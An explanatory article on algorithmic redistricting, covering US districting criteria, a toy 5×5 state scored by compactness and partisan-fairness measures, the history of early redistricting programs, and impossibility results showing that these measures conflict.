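# Algorithmic Redistricting and the Value Choices in Its Objectives

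## How electoral districts are drawn and what an algorithm must be told

Algorithmic redistricting is the use of computer programs to draw electoral districts or to evaluate districts that people have drawn. Most legislators in the United States represent single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes becomes the district's only representative. After each census, held every ten years, the states redraw their district lines to reflect changes in population. A complete division of a state into districts is called a districting plan, or map, and different maps can give the same voters very different legislatures.

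This happens because votes for a losing candidate, and votes beyond what a winner needs, don't help elect anyone. A mapmaker can exploit this by cracking or packing a group's voters. Cracking spreads them thinly over many districts, so that others outnumber them in each. Packing concentrates them in a few districts, which they win by more votes than they need. Gåddie, in *Is the redistricting problem math, systems, or people?*, gives the example that if Black voters can readily control a district in which they are 55% of the population, raising their share to 80% wastes their votes and reduces their influence elsewhere. Drawing lines for political advantage is called gerrymandering, after Elbridge Gerry, the Massachusetts governor whose party benefited from a salamander-shaped district in 1812.

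American law limits the mapmaker with a handful of criteria, and equal population is the strictest. In *Karcher v. Daggett* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a New Jersey congressional plan whose largest district had less than one percent more people than its smallest. The standard is looser for state legislative districts. *Criteria for Districting* (Grofman, 1985) explains that a gap of under 10% between the largest and smallest of these is normally acceptable without special justification. Another criterion, contiguity, means that a person can travel between any two points of a district without leaving it. Grofman calls this a relatively trivial requirement, though people argue about districts whose parts are connected only by water or a bridge.

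Compactness, or how regular a district's shape is, is harder to define, and there are many competing measures of it. Many states also tell mapmakers to keep counties and towns whole, partly to limit gerrymandering. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wells v. Rockefeller* (1969), quoted an earlier warning that districting without regard to such boundaries may be "little more than an open invitation to partisan gerrymandering."

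The federal Voting Rights Act also restricts plans that crack or pack racial and language minorities, and it has led states to draw minority-opportunity districts, where such a group can usually elect its preferred candidate. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) revised the test for challenges to plans under the Act. According to the National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering*, Justice Samuel Alito cited the use of computers to create alternative maps as one of the changes supporting the revision.

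States combine these criteria differently. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL 2021) found contiguity in the rules of all 50 states, keeping counties and towns whole in 44, compactness in 40 and preserving "communities of interest" (areas whose residents share social or economic concerns) in 27. Only five states asked for competitive districts. Congress used to set some criteria, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting Criteria and Considerations* describes recent bills that would do so again. Loyola Law School notes that most states require mapmakers to follow state criteria only as closely "as is practicable", and that federal rules on population and voting rights always take priority. Gåddie adds that the rules often have no clear ranking, and some have no clear measure. A programmer has to replace each "practicable" with a number, which a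 human mapmaker does not need to do.

### A map as a graph

A redistricting program represents a state as a graph, a set of points with lines joining some of them. In *Trade-Offs in Fair Redistricting*, Schutzman (2020) used one point for each voting tabulation district, the smallest unit that reports election results (roughly a precinct), and joined the points of neighboring precincts. A plan with *k* districts labels each precinct with a number from 1 to *k*, which partitions the graph into *k* pieces.

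Two of the legal criteria translate easily. Contiguity requires the precincts that share a label to form one connected piece. For equal population, let *P* be the state's population and *P*ᵢ the population of district *i*. Every district must then satisfy

|*P*ᵢ − *P*/*k*| ≤ ε · *P*/*k*

where ε is the tolerance. Schutzman set ε at 2.5% to keep the computation manageable. That is a sensible choice for an experiment, but it allows far larger gaps than the one in *Karcher*, and the maps in question were congressional.

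The choice of points also limits which maps a program can draw. A program that works with whole precincts cannot split one, so using smaller units such as census blocks allows more plans. Iowa law requires congressional districts to be built from whole counties, which allows fewer. Even so, there are too many plans to list or compare. *Redistricting Algorithms* (Becker and Solomon, 2020) cites an estimate of roughly 10²⁴ ways to make four districts from Iowa's 99 counties. For splitting just 250 Florida precincts into two districts, the estimate is about 5 × 10³⁹.

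### One electorate, three results

A toy state makes the stakes easier to see. Put 25 voters on a 5×5 grid, one to a square. The ten voters in columns 1 and 2 vote Red, the fifteen in columns 3 to 5 vote Blue, and the state needs five contiguous districts of five voters each. Becker and Solomon give the number of ways to do this as 4,006. Here are three of them, with a letter for the district of each square, reading from column 1 to column 5:

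| Grid row | Row plan | Column plan | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A A A A A | A B C D E | A A A A D |
| 2 | B B B B B | A B C D E | A B B D D |
| 3 | C C C C C | A B C D E | B B B D D |
| 4 | D D D D D | A B C D E | C E E E E |
| 5 | E E E E E | A B C D E | C C C C E |
| Seats | Blue 5, Red 0 | Blue 3, Red 2 | Red 3, Blue 2 |

In the row plan, every district has two Red voters and three Blue ones, so Red is cracked as thoroughly as possible and Blue wins every seat. The column plan makes every district unanimous and gives Blue three seats and Red two. In the mixed plan, districts A, B and C each have three Red voters and two Blue ones, while D and E pack in the other nine Blue voters and one Red voter. Red wins a majority of seats with ten of the 25 votes. Three seats is the most Red can win, because winning four would take twelve votes.

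All three plans have exactly equal populations and contiguous districts, so the two rules that American law applies most widely give no reason to prefer one map to another. If a program has only those two rules and returns the row plan, the cause must be elsewhere in its instructions.

### The hope of the 1960s

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey proposed a way around this problem. He reasoned that without an available standard for fair results, reformers should settle for a fair procedure. In the passage that Becker and Solomon reproduce, the procedure has to meet two conditions. It must be completely mechanical, leaving no room for human choice once it is running, and people must choose it without being able to foresee "in any detail the outcome of the process." The second condition is much harder to meet. In the toy state, cutting along the rows is mechanical, but anyone who proposes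 it can foresee that it will produce five Blue seats. Schutzman notes that Vickrey's design included a lot of randomness to further separate the human decisions from the final map.

Vickrey described an algorithm but did not call for a computer. Steingart, in *Law, computing and redistricting in the 1960s*, traces the first redistricting programs to *Baker v. Carr* (1962), in which the Supreme Court let federal courts hear challenges to unequal districts. Tennessee had not reapportioned its legislature since 1901. Moore County, with 2,340 people, sent two representatives to the state assembly, the same number as Rutherford County, with 25,316. Two years later, in *Reynolds v. Sims*, the Court required districts of roughly equal population. This gave mapmakers a numerical target, which made the task well suited to computers.

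Another attraction of computers for James Weaver, an engineer in Delaware, was that "they can't introduce politics if no party affiliation is in their memories," as he recalled in a passage that Steingart quotes. In 1963, Weaver and Hess's *A Procedure for Nonpartisan Districting* offered a method to courts that had to draw a map themselves and did not want to look partisan. They borrowed a program that assigned customers' orders to warehouses at the lowest freight cost, and replaced the customers with small census areas and the warehouses with guessed district centers. Instead of freight cost, the program minimized the sum of each area's population times its squared distance from its assigned center. After each round, the program calculated the true population center of each new district and started again from there, until the assignments stopped changing. For Sussex County, with 73,195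 people and six seats, they tried about twenty sets of starting guesses. Their best plan kept every district within about 1% of the average population.

Weaver and Hess acknowledged that their formula removes discretion from the drawing of lines only "once general principles of representation have been determined". Before the program ran, they had decided to count all residents rather than adults, non-aliens or registered voters, written their own definition of compactness, and decided to respect county lines. Delaware had 35 representatives and three counties, and they calculated that if no district crossed a county line, the average district population in one county would differ from that in another by about 7%. Counting all of Milford, a small city that straddles a county line, with one county would cut the gap to under 2%.

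Chandler Stevens, an independent in the Massachusetts legislature, gave the computer a different role. He displayed the map on a television screen, and the computer scored each change as the user moved towns between districts. According to Steingart, Stevens told a legislative committee that plans could bring district populations within 1% of equality and still vary greatly. The committee went on to consider only plans that met the 1% limit, but it ignored how much such plans could vary. Stevens concluded that "traditional Gerrymandering had plenty of room in which to operate."

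In 1965, the political scientist Stuart Nagel described a program that started from the existing map, moved or traded counties and other units between districts, and kept a change if it improved a score. The score combined population equality with compactness. Nagel accepted that politics would still play a part, and his program let the user add a partisan term. The term could favor either seats in proportion to votes or a gerrymander for the party of the user's choice. The search was the same either way, which is the best evidence from the period that using a computer did not make redistricting neutral.

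A program can draw a map that favors one party even if it has no information about parties. The program that cuts the toy state along its rows has no data on Red or Blue, yet Red wins no seats. Edward Forrest, who worked for an early software company, wrote in 1964 that a computer does not know how to gerrymander, which is true, but he wrongly concluded that its map "can't be anything but unbiased." Outsiders could not check Forrest's own program because the company kept its details secret. New York hired him to help with its redistricting, and in 1965 the state's advisory council concluded that human judgment still handled some of the problems better than machines did.

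By the end of the decade, the worry had become that computers would make gerrymandering easier. Steingart recounts that Harlan, in *Wells v. Rockefeller*, predicted that a computer could produce countless plans with perfectly equal populations, each with different political consequences. Weaver later complained that the parties "took over" and learned to gerrymander by computer.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered blind line-drawing in *Gaffney v. Cummings* (1973). A three-member board in Connecticut had openly drawn almost every legislative district so that the seats would roughly match the two parties' statewide strength. Challengers called the plan a gigantic political gerrymander, but the Court upheld it. The Court warned that working from census figures alone, a "politically mindless approach", might produce "the most grossly gerrymandered results", whether intended or not. It also argued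 that somebody will work out the political effect of a blind map before the state adopts it, and that a legislature that knows the effect and adopts the map anyway has chosen that effect. This is how Vickrey's second condition fails. The warning about gerrymandered results has weaker support, since the Court offered no measurements. The toy state proves that a blind rule can produce a lopsided map, but how often this happens in real states is an empirical question.

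### What someone has to decide

The computer scientists Becker and Solomon point out that a computer has no built-in way to assess a plan, so a human must first define what makes one plan better than another. The algorithm's specification is everything people give it for this purpose. Writing a specification requires at least six decisions.

1. Which criteria count. Five states ask for competitive districts and the rest don't. Leaving a criterion out is a decision as well. Without party data a program cannot aim at a partisan result, but its map will have one.

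2. How to measure each criterion. "Equal population" sounds settled until someone asks who is in the population. Gåddie points out that in 2008 New York's 20th congressional district cast 325,706 votes for the two main presidential candidates and its 16th cast 167,108, even though the law equalizes congressional districts by total population. Districts with equal numbers of voters would look quite different.

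3. Whether a criterion is a constraint or an objective. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. An objective is a quantity that the algorithm tries to make as large or as small as possible. As a constraint, Delaware's county lines force the 7% gap. If the objective were instead to cross them as seldom as possible, the program could cross one where equal population required it. Some criteria resist both treatments, and Becker and Solomon name compliance with the Voting Rights Act as one that is hard to write as a formal constraint.

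4. How much weight each objective gets. Suppose a program minimizes α × (counties split) + β × (population deviation in percent). One plan splits three counties and deviates by 1%, and another splits one county and deviates by 4%. With both weights at 1, the first plan wins by 4 to 5. Double α and the second wins by 6 to 7. Nothing in mathematics says which α is right. Becker and Solomon call the weighting "expressly human" and warn that even small adjustments can have drastic consequences.

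5. How to search. Some programs sample many plans, and others try to improve one plan step by step. Becker and Solomon report that no algorithm fast enough for practical use can find the best possible plan under any but trivial scores. The method, the starting point and the moment of stopping therefore all help to determine the map. Weaver and Hess got their best plan for Sussex County from starting guesses that were not the obvious population centers, and said themselves that a better plan might exist.

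6. Who picks from the output. Alfred de Grazia, a political scientist who opposed strict population equality, imagined in 1963 a machine that produced millions of equal-population maps, and asked "which of these millions should be chosen?" Weaver and Hess had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. After they threw out every plan that was worse than another on both population and compactness, several could remain, with "no formalized process for choosing" among them. They suggested that a court or legislature could make an ad hoc judgment, or commit itself beforehand to a rule such as taking the most compact plan within a 10% population deviation. Committing beforehand does rule out shopping among the finished maps, provided that nobody has run the program before settling on the rule.

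## What shape scores measure and reward

Lawmakers ask for compact districts because a district with long arms that reach distant neighborhoods probably did not get that way by accident. Duchin and Tenner (2018), in *Discrete geometry for electoral geography*, give two more reasons. Any limit on mapmakers is a check on their power, and people can travel a compact district easily and are more likely to recognize it as one place. None of this tells a programmer what to calculate. Four of the most common answers are:

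- The Polsby-Popper score is 4π × area / perimeter². A circle scores 1 and everything else scores less. Jagged or winding borders cost the most, since they add to the perimeter without adding much area.
- The Reock score is the district's area divided by the area of the smallest circle that contains it. Long, thin districts do badly because most of their circle is empty.
- The convex hull score is the district's area divided by the area of its convex hull, the shape that a rubber band would make if someone stretched it around the district. Indentations lower it.
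- The cut-edges score is the number of pairs (*u*, *v*) of neighboring precincts, or other units, for which district(*u*) ≠ district(*v*). It applies to a whole plan, and lower is better.

The outline-based scores can give the same shape opposite ratings. *The Gerrymandering Jumble* (Bar-Natan, Najt and Schutzman, 2019) points out that a very long, thin rectangle has a perfect convex hull score and a terrible Polsby-Popper score, while a circle with a ragged edge has the reverse. The number of cut edges can be the same for every plan. Becker and Solomon found that all ten ways of dividing a 3×3 grid into three equal districts cut six edges.

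### Scoring the toy state

Each district in the toy state of 25 voters consists of five unit squares. A strip has a perimeter of 12, so its Polsby-Popper score is 4π × 5 / 144, or 0.436. The L-shaped districts in the mixed plan (A, C and E) also have a perimeter of 12 and get the same score. Districts B and D each contain a 2×2 block, which shortens the perimeter to 10 and raises the score to 0.628. The same arithmetic for the other measures gives:

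| | Row plan | Column plan | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Polsby-Popper | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.513 |
| Average Reock | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.387 |
| Average convex hull | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Cut edges (lower is better) | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Seats | Blue 5, Red 0 | Blue 3, Red 2 | Red 3, Blue 2 |

A program that picks the most compact of these three plans by Polsby-Popper, Reock or cut edges returns the mixed plan, in which 40% of the voters win most of the seats. The mixed plan comes last on the convex hull score, because an L-shaped district has an indentation and a strip does not. The row and column plans tie for first on that score. No score that ignores orientation can break the tie, since one plan is the other turned on its side, but the choice between them determines whether Red gets two seats or none.

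Compactness does not always favor Red. Suppose the bottom row is one district, and each of the two 2×5 blocks above it is split into two districts, each built around a 2×2 square. The average Polsby-Popper score rises to 0.590, and Blue wins three seats to Red's two. The partisan effect of a compactness objective depends on where voters live and which plans the program considers.

### When the measures disagree on real maps

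Shape scores also conflict on real maps. *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025) compared New Hampshire's five-district Executive Council map with an ensemble, a large set of computer-generated plans. The real map's average Polsby-Popper score was at the ensemble's most common value, but the map had many more cut edges than the simulated plans, so both its defenders and its critics could cite an accurate score.

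Tapp (2025), in *Revisiting Compactness for District Plans*, explains how such a gap can arise. Total perimeter is the combined length of all the borders between districts. The number of cut edges counts each stretch of those borders between two precincts as 1, however long it is. City precincts are small and tightly packed, so a district line through a city cuts many edges while adding little length.

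Tapp tested this by generating 50,000 maps of North Carolina's congressional districts with a standard sampling program and 50,000 more with a version that favored short border segments. The second batch did better on Polsby-Popper and total perimeter but worse on cut edges, and its district lines tended to run through cities. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Sampling Balanced and Compact Redistricting Plans* (2020) likewise notes that plans with few cut edges tend to keep lines out of the middle of urban areas. Choosing between perimeter-based measures and cut edges is therefore partly a choice about whether to split cities. Tapp did not measure the effect on seats, but one seems likely because American city voters lean heavily toward one party.

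Most laws leave the choice of measure open. When Pennsylvania's congressional map was in litigation in 2018, a court order required every proposed plan to include five compactness measures but did not specify which mattered most or how to compare two plans. Duchin and Tenner's formulas show that two of the five measures, Schwartzberg and Polsby-Popper, rank districts identically if the analyst measures the perimeter the same way for both, because the Schwartzberg score is the Polsby-Popper score raised to the power −1/2.

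Iowa law names its shape measures. One is the difference between a district's length and width, with zero as the ideal. *Computational Redistricting of Iowa's Congressional Districts* (2025) repeats an older criticism that this measure depends only on the district's northernmost, southernmost, easternmost and westernmost points. A thin cross with four equal arms would therefore get a perfect score.

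### From a formula to a number

A law that named the Polsby-Popper score would still leave a lot undecided. The formula assumes that a district is a single piece, but Barnes and Solomon (2018), in *Gerrymandering and Compactness*, counted 84 of 441 congressional districts that were not, mostly because of features such as islands. For a district made of two circular islands of the same size, adding the islands' scores gives 2, which is above the maximum of 1. Dividing the total area by the sum of the squared perimeters, and multiplying by 4π, gives 1.

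The detail of the map data matters more. A coastline gets longer as the map gets finer, because more inlets appear, and the formula squares the perimeter. Duchin and Tenner measured California's 53rd congressional district in three versions of the Census Bureau's simplified maps. From the coarsest to the finest, its perimeter grew by 81% and its area by less than 9%, and the district fell from 61st to 292nd of 435 in the Polsby-Popper ranking. The example is deliberately extreme, since the Bureau warns people not to calculate areas or perimeters from these files. But even the most detailed data leaves open whether to count water as part of a district, and there is no standard for this. Alabama's 1st district ranks 318th in the Bureau's most precise files and 367th in its simplified ones, which handle the Gulf coast differently.

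Projecting the globe onto a flat map also distorts shape scores, by an amount that depends on the projection. Bar-Natan and colleagues proved that no map projection preserves the ranking of all possible shapes by Polsby-Popper, Reock or convex hull. The proof for Polsby-Popper uses the fact that every circle on a flat map scores 1, whatever its size, while on a sphere larger circular caps score higher. Any cap B on the sphere contains a smaller region A that appears as a circle on the map. A scores lower than B on the sphere because it is smaller. On the map, A scores 1, the highest possible score, so B no longer ranks above it.

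Congressional districts are small compared with the Earth, so the theorem alone is a poor guide to how much projection matters in practice. Bar-Natan and colleagues therefore tried the plain latitude-longitude grid, the default in the Census Bureau's files. The Polsby-Popper and convex hull rankings barely changed, but some Reock scores changed by 0.1 or more, so using the wrong projection can be a real problem. The choice among suitable projections makes almost no difference. Barnes and Solomon found that switching between projections suited to a district and ones suited to the mainland United States changed scores by less than 0.009 in 99% of cases.

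Barnes and Solomon tested the combined effect of these choices on ten congressional districts widely regarded as gerrymandered, using a program to search for the settings that made each district look worst and best. North Carolina's 1st, Illinois's 4th and Pennsylvania's 7th could go from obvious outliers to about average. North Carolina's 12th and Texas's 35th could not, although they moved closer to the average. Because the program could change the compactness score, the data and the projection, the experiment shows what a determined advocate could do if nobody fixed the rules beforehand, rather than the error an honest analyst should expect from one carefully defined score.

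Duchin and Tenner propose scoring districts from the graph of census units instead of from their outlines. Elections depend on where people are, but moving an empty mountain from one district to another can change both districts' outline-based scores, and almost 45% of census blocks had no residents in 2010. A graph-based score could, for example, divide the number of units in a district by the square of the number on its boundary, with both weighted by population. Such a score doesn't depend on the map projection, and coastlines should affect it less, though they leave that to be tested. Someone still has to pick the units, decide whether units that touch only at a corner are neighbors, and choose whether to weight by population. Tapp notes a related weakness in counting cut edges. The count grows without limit as the units get smaller, so it can only compare plans built from the same units.

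### Do people know a compact district when they see one?

The five most popular compactness formulas rank the same four Alabama districts in five different orders. They may disagree because each captures only part of an idea that people share. Kaufman, King and Komisarchik (2021) test this explanation in *How to Measure Legislative District Compactness*.

Their first attempt failed. They showed 40 online workers 20 pairs of districts and asked which district in each pair was more compact. On average, two workers agreed on 54% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the same workers saw the same pairs two weeks later, they gave the same answer only 65% of the time.

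The researchers then asked new respondents to rank 100 districts all at once, with the original pairs hidden among them. Agreement between people on those pairs rose to 75%, and agreement with their own earlier ranking rose to 88%. Kaufman and colleagues suspect that people comparing pairs tend to switch criteria as they go, judging one pair by roundness and the next by length, while people ranking a long list tend to settle on one.

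The researchers trained a statistical model on people's rankings of six sets of 100 districts to predict the order from shape alone. On sets left out of training, its predictions correlated with people's rankings at between 0.92 and 0.96. For the main test, 96 judges and public officials with some responsibility for redistricting and 102 other people, from students to expert witnesses, ranked 20 new districts. The model predicted every group's rankings well, with no significant differences between groups. Outsiders can't recheck the judges' answers because the researchers promised to keep them confidential.

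This is good evidence that people share a sense of shape. They like squarish districts without arms, islands or ragged edges. No familiar formula reproduces it reliably. Across 778 legislative maps, the convex hull score came closest in 54.5% and Polsby-Popper in 31.0%. Polsby-Popper's correlation with the new measure was 0.95 in Indiana's 1970 map but −0.37 in its 1890 map.

However, a court would need agreement on more than this. Respondents saw only outlines. The researchers hid which party each district would help because they expected that knowledge to bias the answers, but everyone in a real dispute would know it. The near-random answers about pairs are also a problem, since a court may have to compare just two districts or two plans. And people can agree that a district is square without agreeing that it is fair. In the toy state, the squarest districts, B and D, belong to the plan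 in which the minority wins.

### How a blind map can favor a party

In many American states, one party's voters are much more concentrated than the other's. In *Unintentional Gerrymandering*, Chen and Rodden (2013) studied Florida in the 2000 presidential election, which was practically a tie there. Al Gore, the Democrat, won more than 80% of the vote in almost 800 precincts, while George W. Bush did so in only 80. The most Democratic precincts also tended to sit next to each other. A district built outward from the middle of Miami fills with Democrats, who win it by far more than they need. College towns like Gainesville are too small to fill a district, so Republicans in the surrounding area outvote the Democrats there. The result looks like packing and cracking, but it can happen without anyone intending it.

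To measure the effect, Chen and Rodden wrote a program that used no data on party or race. It starts with every precinct as its own district, then repeatedly picks a district at random and merges it with the bordering district whose center is nearest, until the right number of districts remains. Then it moves precincts from fuller districts to emptier ones, choosing precincts far from the old district's center and close to the new one's, until every population is within 5% of the target. When they divided Florida into 25 districts this way, Bush, with half the vote, carried an average of 61.2% of the districts.

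To test whether compactness caused this tilt, Chen and Rodden wrote another version that merged bordering districts at random, without trying to make them compact. Bush carried 63.5% of the resulting districts. The tilt therefore comes from joining neighboring areas in a state where Democrats live close together. In this comparison, compactness does not add to the tilt and may even reduce it slightly.

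Compactness rules can also constrain one party more than the other. Chen and Rodden suggest that a clever Democratic mapmaker might offset the Republican tilt with districts that radiate out from the city centers or snake between small Democratic towns, which are the shapes that compactness rules are meant to prevent. A Republican mapmaker in Florida has much less need of such shapes, since drawing lines at random already works well for Republicans there.

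The party that benefits varies by state. Chen and Rodden ran their program on the states where they could match precinct results to maps, after adjusting each state's vote to a tie. Republicans had an advantage of more than 5% of legislative seats in about half of these states, but New Jersey, where Democrats are spread along an urban corridor without a large rural fringe, leaned modestly Democratic. The program ignored county lines and the Voting Rights Act, and the votes are from 2000, so the results don't reflect where voters have moved since. *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition* (2025) uses separate simulated plans for two redistricting cycles so that a change in where people live is not mistaken for a change in gerrymandering.

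### Does a compactness rule limit manipulation?

Defenders of compactness rules can accept all of this and still argue that a rule with a known bias is better than letting politicians draw districts however they like, and that anyone can check a shape score.

The claim that shape scores can be checked holds if the law fixes the formula, the data file, the treatment of water and islands, and the set of districts for comparison before anyone draws a map. Barnes and Solomon also want courts to reject numerical arguments unless the code is public. Under these conditions, two opponents scoring the same map will get the same result. They need no election results and no theory of what a fair outcome would be, which is an advantage over measures of partisan fairness.

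The claim about manipulation is weaker. *Partisan gerrymandering with geographically compact districts* (2017) models a state as an even number of voters around a circle and divides them into two equal districts, each an unbroken arc. For a suitable layout of voters, this is like cutting a flat state in half with a straight line, which is about as compact as a plan can get. If Blue leads by at least four votes overall, a Blue mapmaker can win both districts by turning the line one voter at a time. Each turn changes Blue's lead on a given side by at most two votes, and the two sides have changed places after a half turn, so at some point the lead must be split almost evenly. A Red mapmaker would keep turning until Red had a majority on one side, if any angle allowed it. The shapes would not show which mapmaker drew the line. *Fair redistricting is hard* (2018) also concludes that an extreme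 partisan gerrymander is possible with compact districts of equal population.

These are arguments about what can happen, and a rule that fails in the worst case may still help in ordinary ones. Chen and Rodden's Florida simulations give a hint of this. Bush carried between 14 and 17 of the 25 districts in the compact maps, and between 14 and 19 in a batch of non-compact ones. But the non-compact batch had 250 maps and the compact one only 25, so some of the extra spread is expected from drawing more maps. A rule that kept the state within the compact range would also still have allowed the map that Florida's Republican legislature enacted in 2002, under which Bush would have carried exactly 17 districts.

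In 2010, Florida voters approved compactness requirements and a ban on drawing maps to favor a party, after a campaign by left-wing groups unhappy with Republican majorities. Chen and Rodden predicted that such reforms would probably lock in much of the Republican advantage in Florida and similar states. They advised reformers to worry less about mapmakers' intent and to test directly whether a plan is likely to treat the two parties equally.

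## Partisan fairness formulas and why they disagree

Chen and Rodden advised testing whether a plan treats two parties equally, which requires a formula for equal treatment. The five measures below all use the parties' vote shares in each district, but they can rank the same maps differently because each is based on a different idea of fair representation. Here, *V* is a party's share of the statewide vote, *S* is its share of the seats, and *v*₁ to *v*ₖ are its vote shares in the *k* districts, from lowest to highest.

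### Five ideas of a fair result

Proportionality means that *S* equals *V*, so a party with 40% of the votes gets 40% of the seats. The idea is that a legislature should reflect the makeup of the electorate. Single-member districts can't always deliver this. *Implementing partisan symmetry* (DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of Massachusetts, where Republican voters are spread so evenly that, in several recent elections, no combination of whole precincts would have formed a district with a Republican majority.

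The efficiency gap compares the parties' wasted votes (those that don't help elect anyone), treating half of a district's votes as enough to win it. The idea is that district lines should not make one party's votes less effective than the other's. Suppose that turnout is the same everywhere, and measure votes as a share of the district. Where Blue wins with share *v*, Blue wastes *v* − ½ and Red wastes 1 − *v*, so Red wastes 3/2 − 2*v* more than Blue. Where Blue loses, the difference is ½ − 2*v*. Averaging over all districts gives

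efficiency gap = (*S* − ½) − 2(*V* − ½)

A positive result favors Blue. *On partisan bias in redistricting* (2019) also expresses the gap in terms of vote and seat margins. The formula has no term for where voters live or how close each race was. *Political districting without geography* (2021) points out that, for a given vote share, the gap depends only on how much of the population lives in districts each party wins. Many people are surprised that, because of the 2 in the formula, a party with 60% of the vote should get 70% of the seats and a party with 75% should get all of them.

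The mean-median difference is a party's median district vote share minus its mean district vote share. When a party's voters are packed into a few districts, those districts pull up its mean but not its median, so the difference is negative. The measure is based on the idea that half the votes should be enough to win half the seats.

Partisan symmetry is the idea that the two parties should win the same share of seats for the same share of the vote. If Republicans win 40% of the seats with 30% of the vote, Democrats should also win 40% of the seats when they have 30% of the vote. Real elections rarely provide both results, so analysts estimate the missing one, usually by assuming a uniform swing, which changes a party's vote share by the same amount in every district. The simplest symmetry score, partisan bias, is the share of seats a party would win if such a swing tied the statewide vote,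 minus one half.

Competitiveness is the number of districts that either party could realistically win. It reflects the idea that voters should be able to replace their representatives. There is no agreed cutoff for what counts as a competitive race.

### Scoring the toy state again

Blue has 60% of the vote in the toy state. Its share of the vote is 0.6 in every district of the row plan. Its district shares are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 in the column plan, and 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 1 in the mixed plan. In theory, a positive score means that a plan favors Blue.

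| | Row plan | Column plan | Mixed plan | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | Blue 5, Red 0 | Blue 3, Red 2 | Red 3, Blue 2 | |
| Seat share minus vote share | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | Column |
| Efficiency gap | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | Column |
| Mean-median difference | 0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | Row |
| Districts decided by one vote | 5 | 0 | 3 | Row |
| Average Polsby-Popper score | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.513 | Mixed |

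Each of the three plans is the best by some respectable measure. The row plan gives Red no seats with 40% of the voters, yet it has a perfect mean-median score. It is also perfectly symmetric, since all its districts are alike, and it is as competitive as a plan with five voters per district can be. If one Blue voter in each row switched sides, Red would win every seat. Someone who cares most about responsiveness could defend this map in good faith.

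The column plan is exactly proportional, but all its districts are unanimous, so no single voter can change a result. *An impossibility theorem for gerrymandering* (Alexeev and Mixon, 2017) reports that Stephanopoulos and McGhee, who invented the efficiency gap, suggested treating a gap of 8% or more as a sign of possible gerrymandering. The column plan's gap is 10%, which is over that threshold, and a gap of zero would require Blue to win three and a half seats.

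The two formulas also differ on which party the column plan helps, with the efficiency gap slightly favoring Red and the mean-median difference heavily favoring Blue. Under uniform swing, a mean-median difference of +0.4 implies that Blue could hold half the seats with about 10% of the vote. That swing is impossible because it would push Blue's vote in the two Red districts below zero.

### An impossibility theorem

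In the toy state, compactness and the efficiency gap merely favor different plans. Alexeev and Mixon proved that in some states no plan can do even modestly well on both. They consider three requirements:

- Equal population: the number of voters in each district is within some fixed percentage of the average.
- Compactness: every district's Polsby-Popper score is above some fixed minimum.
- Partisan efficiency: whenever the statewide vote is close enough, the efficiency gap stays below one half by some fixed amount. (One half is about as large as the gap can get.)

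The theorem is that for any limits on population differences, Polsby-Popper scores and efficiency gaps, and any number of districts, there is some arrangement of voters for which every plan breaks at least one limit. This is true even if a court lets district populations vary by 90%, accepts Polsby-Popper scores of 0.01 and allows efficiency gaps of 49%. The model assumes two parties and a square state, though the square shape is only for convenience. It doesn't require districts to be contiguous, so allowing noncontiguous districts wouldn't remove the conflict.

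The proof divides a state into an *n* × *n* grid of small squares, each with the same mix of voters and party A slightly ahead of party B. Party A leads in every square wholly inside a district. Party B can gain ground only in the squares that the district's border cuts through, where the border can take in B's voters and leave out A's. The number of whole squares grows with the district's area times *n*², while the number of cut squares grows only with its perimeter times *n*. The compactness rule limits the perimeter, and the population rule keeps the district from shrinking to almost nothing. If the squares are small enough, B's gains along the border therefore can't make up for A's lead, and A wins every district. B has wasted nearly half of all the votes cast and A almost none, so the efficiency gap is close to one half.

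Alexeev and Mixon also constructed an example with 64 squares, each containing five A voters and four B voters. A method that ignores party and cuts the state along short straight lines produced five districts, all with Polsby-Popper scores above 0.70. Party B won 44% of the vote but none of the districts, and the efficiency gap was over 38%. When the two drew districts by hand to pick up clusters of B voters, the gap fell to about 2%, but the lowest Polsby-Popper score was about 0.12.

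This doesn't show that compactness and a small gap conflict in any particular state. If all of A's voters lived in the west and all of B's lived in the east, tidy districts with a small gap would be easy to draw. Real states lie between this and the perfect mixture, and Alexeev and Mixon don't say where. They warn that a cluster of minority-party voters isn't always enough, since Democrats held every seat in Massachusetts without any bizarre districts. *Compact majority-minority districts almost never exist* (2024) extends the argument to a model that places voters at random. In that model, a district in which the minority has a majority must split a constant fraction of the precincts, so its border has to wind through the whole area.

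The proof doesn't carry over easily to the Reock or convex hull scores, but the same example shows a conflict between compactness and any fairness rule that forbids a slight majority from winning every seat, including the efficiency gap and proportionality. This is a good reason not to write fixed cutoffs for compactness and partisan fairness into a law for every state. However, it is weak justification for a lopsided map in a particular state unless someone has checked whether the conflict arises with that state's voters.

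### Symmetry in a lopsided state

DeFord and colleagues found a different kind of problem with partisan symmetry. They proved that under uniform swing, a plan is perfectly symmetric exactly when its district vote shares are symmetric around their mean:

(*v*ᵢ + *v*ₖ₊₁₋ᵢ) / 2 = mean vote share, for every *i*

For a perfect score, the lowest and highest shares must average to the mean, as must the second lowest and second highest, and so on. Shares of 37%, 47%, 57% and 67% meet this condition, but changing the last one to 60% breaks the symmetry. They argue that anyone who thinks symmetry captures a civic principle has to explain why this spacing of numbers captures it.

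In a state with four districts and one dominant party, the spacing causes trouble. The median is then the average of *v*₂ and *v*₃, and a line of algebra turns the mean-median difference into

mean − (*v*₁ + *v*₄) / 2

Utah has four congressional districts, and Republicans won 71.55% of the two-party vote in its 2016 U.S. Senate race. If Democrats win a seat, the lowest Republican share in any district, *v*₁, is at most 50%, and the score must be pro-Republican unless the most Republican district is at least 93.1% Republican. DeFord and colleagues found that a district could not reach that share, because even the state's most Republican precincts, combined without requiring them to touch, were only 88.8% Republican.

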